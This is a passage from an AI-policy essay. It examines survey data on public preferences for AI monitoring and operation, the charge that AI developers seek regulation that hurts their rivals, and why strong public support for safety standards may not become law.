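The more important people considered monitoring, the more likely they were to choose a multinational partnership. For each extra point of importance, the odds of choosing the partnership rather than "none of the above" were 23% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were 9% lower. Over five points, the odds were 2.8 times as high for the partnership and about 40% lower for private firms. Voluntary commitments may do least to reassure the people who most want monitoring, because they leave private firms in charge.

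However, RAND's question about who should operate advanced AI doesn't quite measure trust in a regulator. Someone who chose private firms might still want the government to regulate them strictly, just as a passenger may want airlines to operate aircraft and a government agency to inspect them.

Of the same respondents, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. Those more concerned about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. A developer who warns about China as well as rogue AI may therefore persuade some people that American companies should keep control.

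### The charge that developers want rules that suit them

Critics accuse developers both of making promises to avoid laws and of asking for laws to hurt their competitors. A company could combine the two strategies by supporting a mild law to prevent a harsh one. Dana and Nadler cite an analysis by Denicolò (2008) in which a company adopts stricter measures than the law requires to trigger tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs. On this view, Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model could be a way to invite regulation as well as a substitute for it.

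A leading developer could profit from asking for a safety law if the sales it took from rivals driven out of business earned it more than the law cost. In an invented example, the law costs the leader $50 million a year and closes smaller rivals with combined sales of $400 million. If the leader picks up 40% of those sales and half of that revenue is profit, it gains $80 million and ends up $30 million better off. If the law exempts the smaller rivals, the leader still pays $50 million but gains nothing from them.

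A developer that keeps supporting the law after legislators add the exemption therefore has a good but incomplete answer to the charge, since the law might still hurt a large competitor that has spent less on safety. Amodei's proposed "speed limits" are harder to judge. They would probably restrict the most advanced companies first, including his own, but slowing everyone down may also keep those companies ahead.

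Even a self-serving proposal can be a good law. A factory owner who has already installed filters may support a law requiring them mainly because it will cost competitors money, but the law still makes the air cleaner. Whether an AI law would reduce the danger at a reasonable cost matters more than whether its supporters have pure motives. Their motives matter most for details that outsiders find hard to check, such as which tests count as an adequate audit. Legislators could leave those details to people who don't work for the companies.

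Public suspicion of AI companies' proposals does not necessarily reduce demand for regulation. Many Americans think these proposals are meant mainly to benefit the companies, yet most voters in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred government-led standards. The public may want a law written by someone other than the companies.

### From public demand to law

Legislators may not pass regulation even when large majorities support it. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and leaves much to the market, fits public preferences worse than the European or Chinese approach, even among American respondents.

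Proposals to stop states from regulating AI are another example. They have come up repeatedly at the federal level, but only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey supported them. Half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

One reason for the gap is that legislators care about how many votes an issue will change. Suppose 86% of voters support safety standards and 9% oppose them, as in the Quinnipiac poll, but only 2% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 30% of opponents. (The last two figures are invented.) A legislator who votes for the standards then gains the votes of 1.7% of the electorate and loses those of 2.7%.

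If 4% of supporters would change their vote instead of 2%, the gain is 3.4% and the standards become a winning issue. So developers' promises could make a law less likely by making it feel less urgent to supporters, even if nobody's answer to Quinnipiac's question changed. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments also suggest that promises can influence officials directly, so a law could lose support in government while the public still wanted it.

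Promises may also help legislators. When Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access, they show that such access is practical, and legislators can write the same arrangement into law. Dana and Nadler cite research by Lyon and Maxwell (2016) suggesting that regulators may demand more from companies that have advertised their good behaviour, which gives companies a reason not to promise too much.

Even if a country has many promises from developers and few laws, the promises may not have prevented the laws. Dana and Nadler note that American activists often pressure companies because they expect federal legislation to be slow or easy to block. The president's opposition to stricter AI regulation could also explain both why Congress has not passed it and why the developers' commitments are voluntary.
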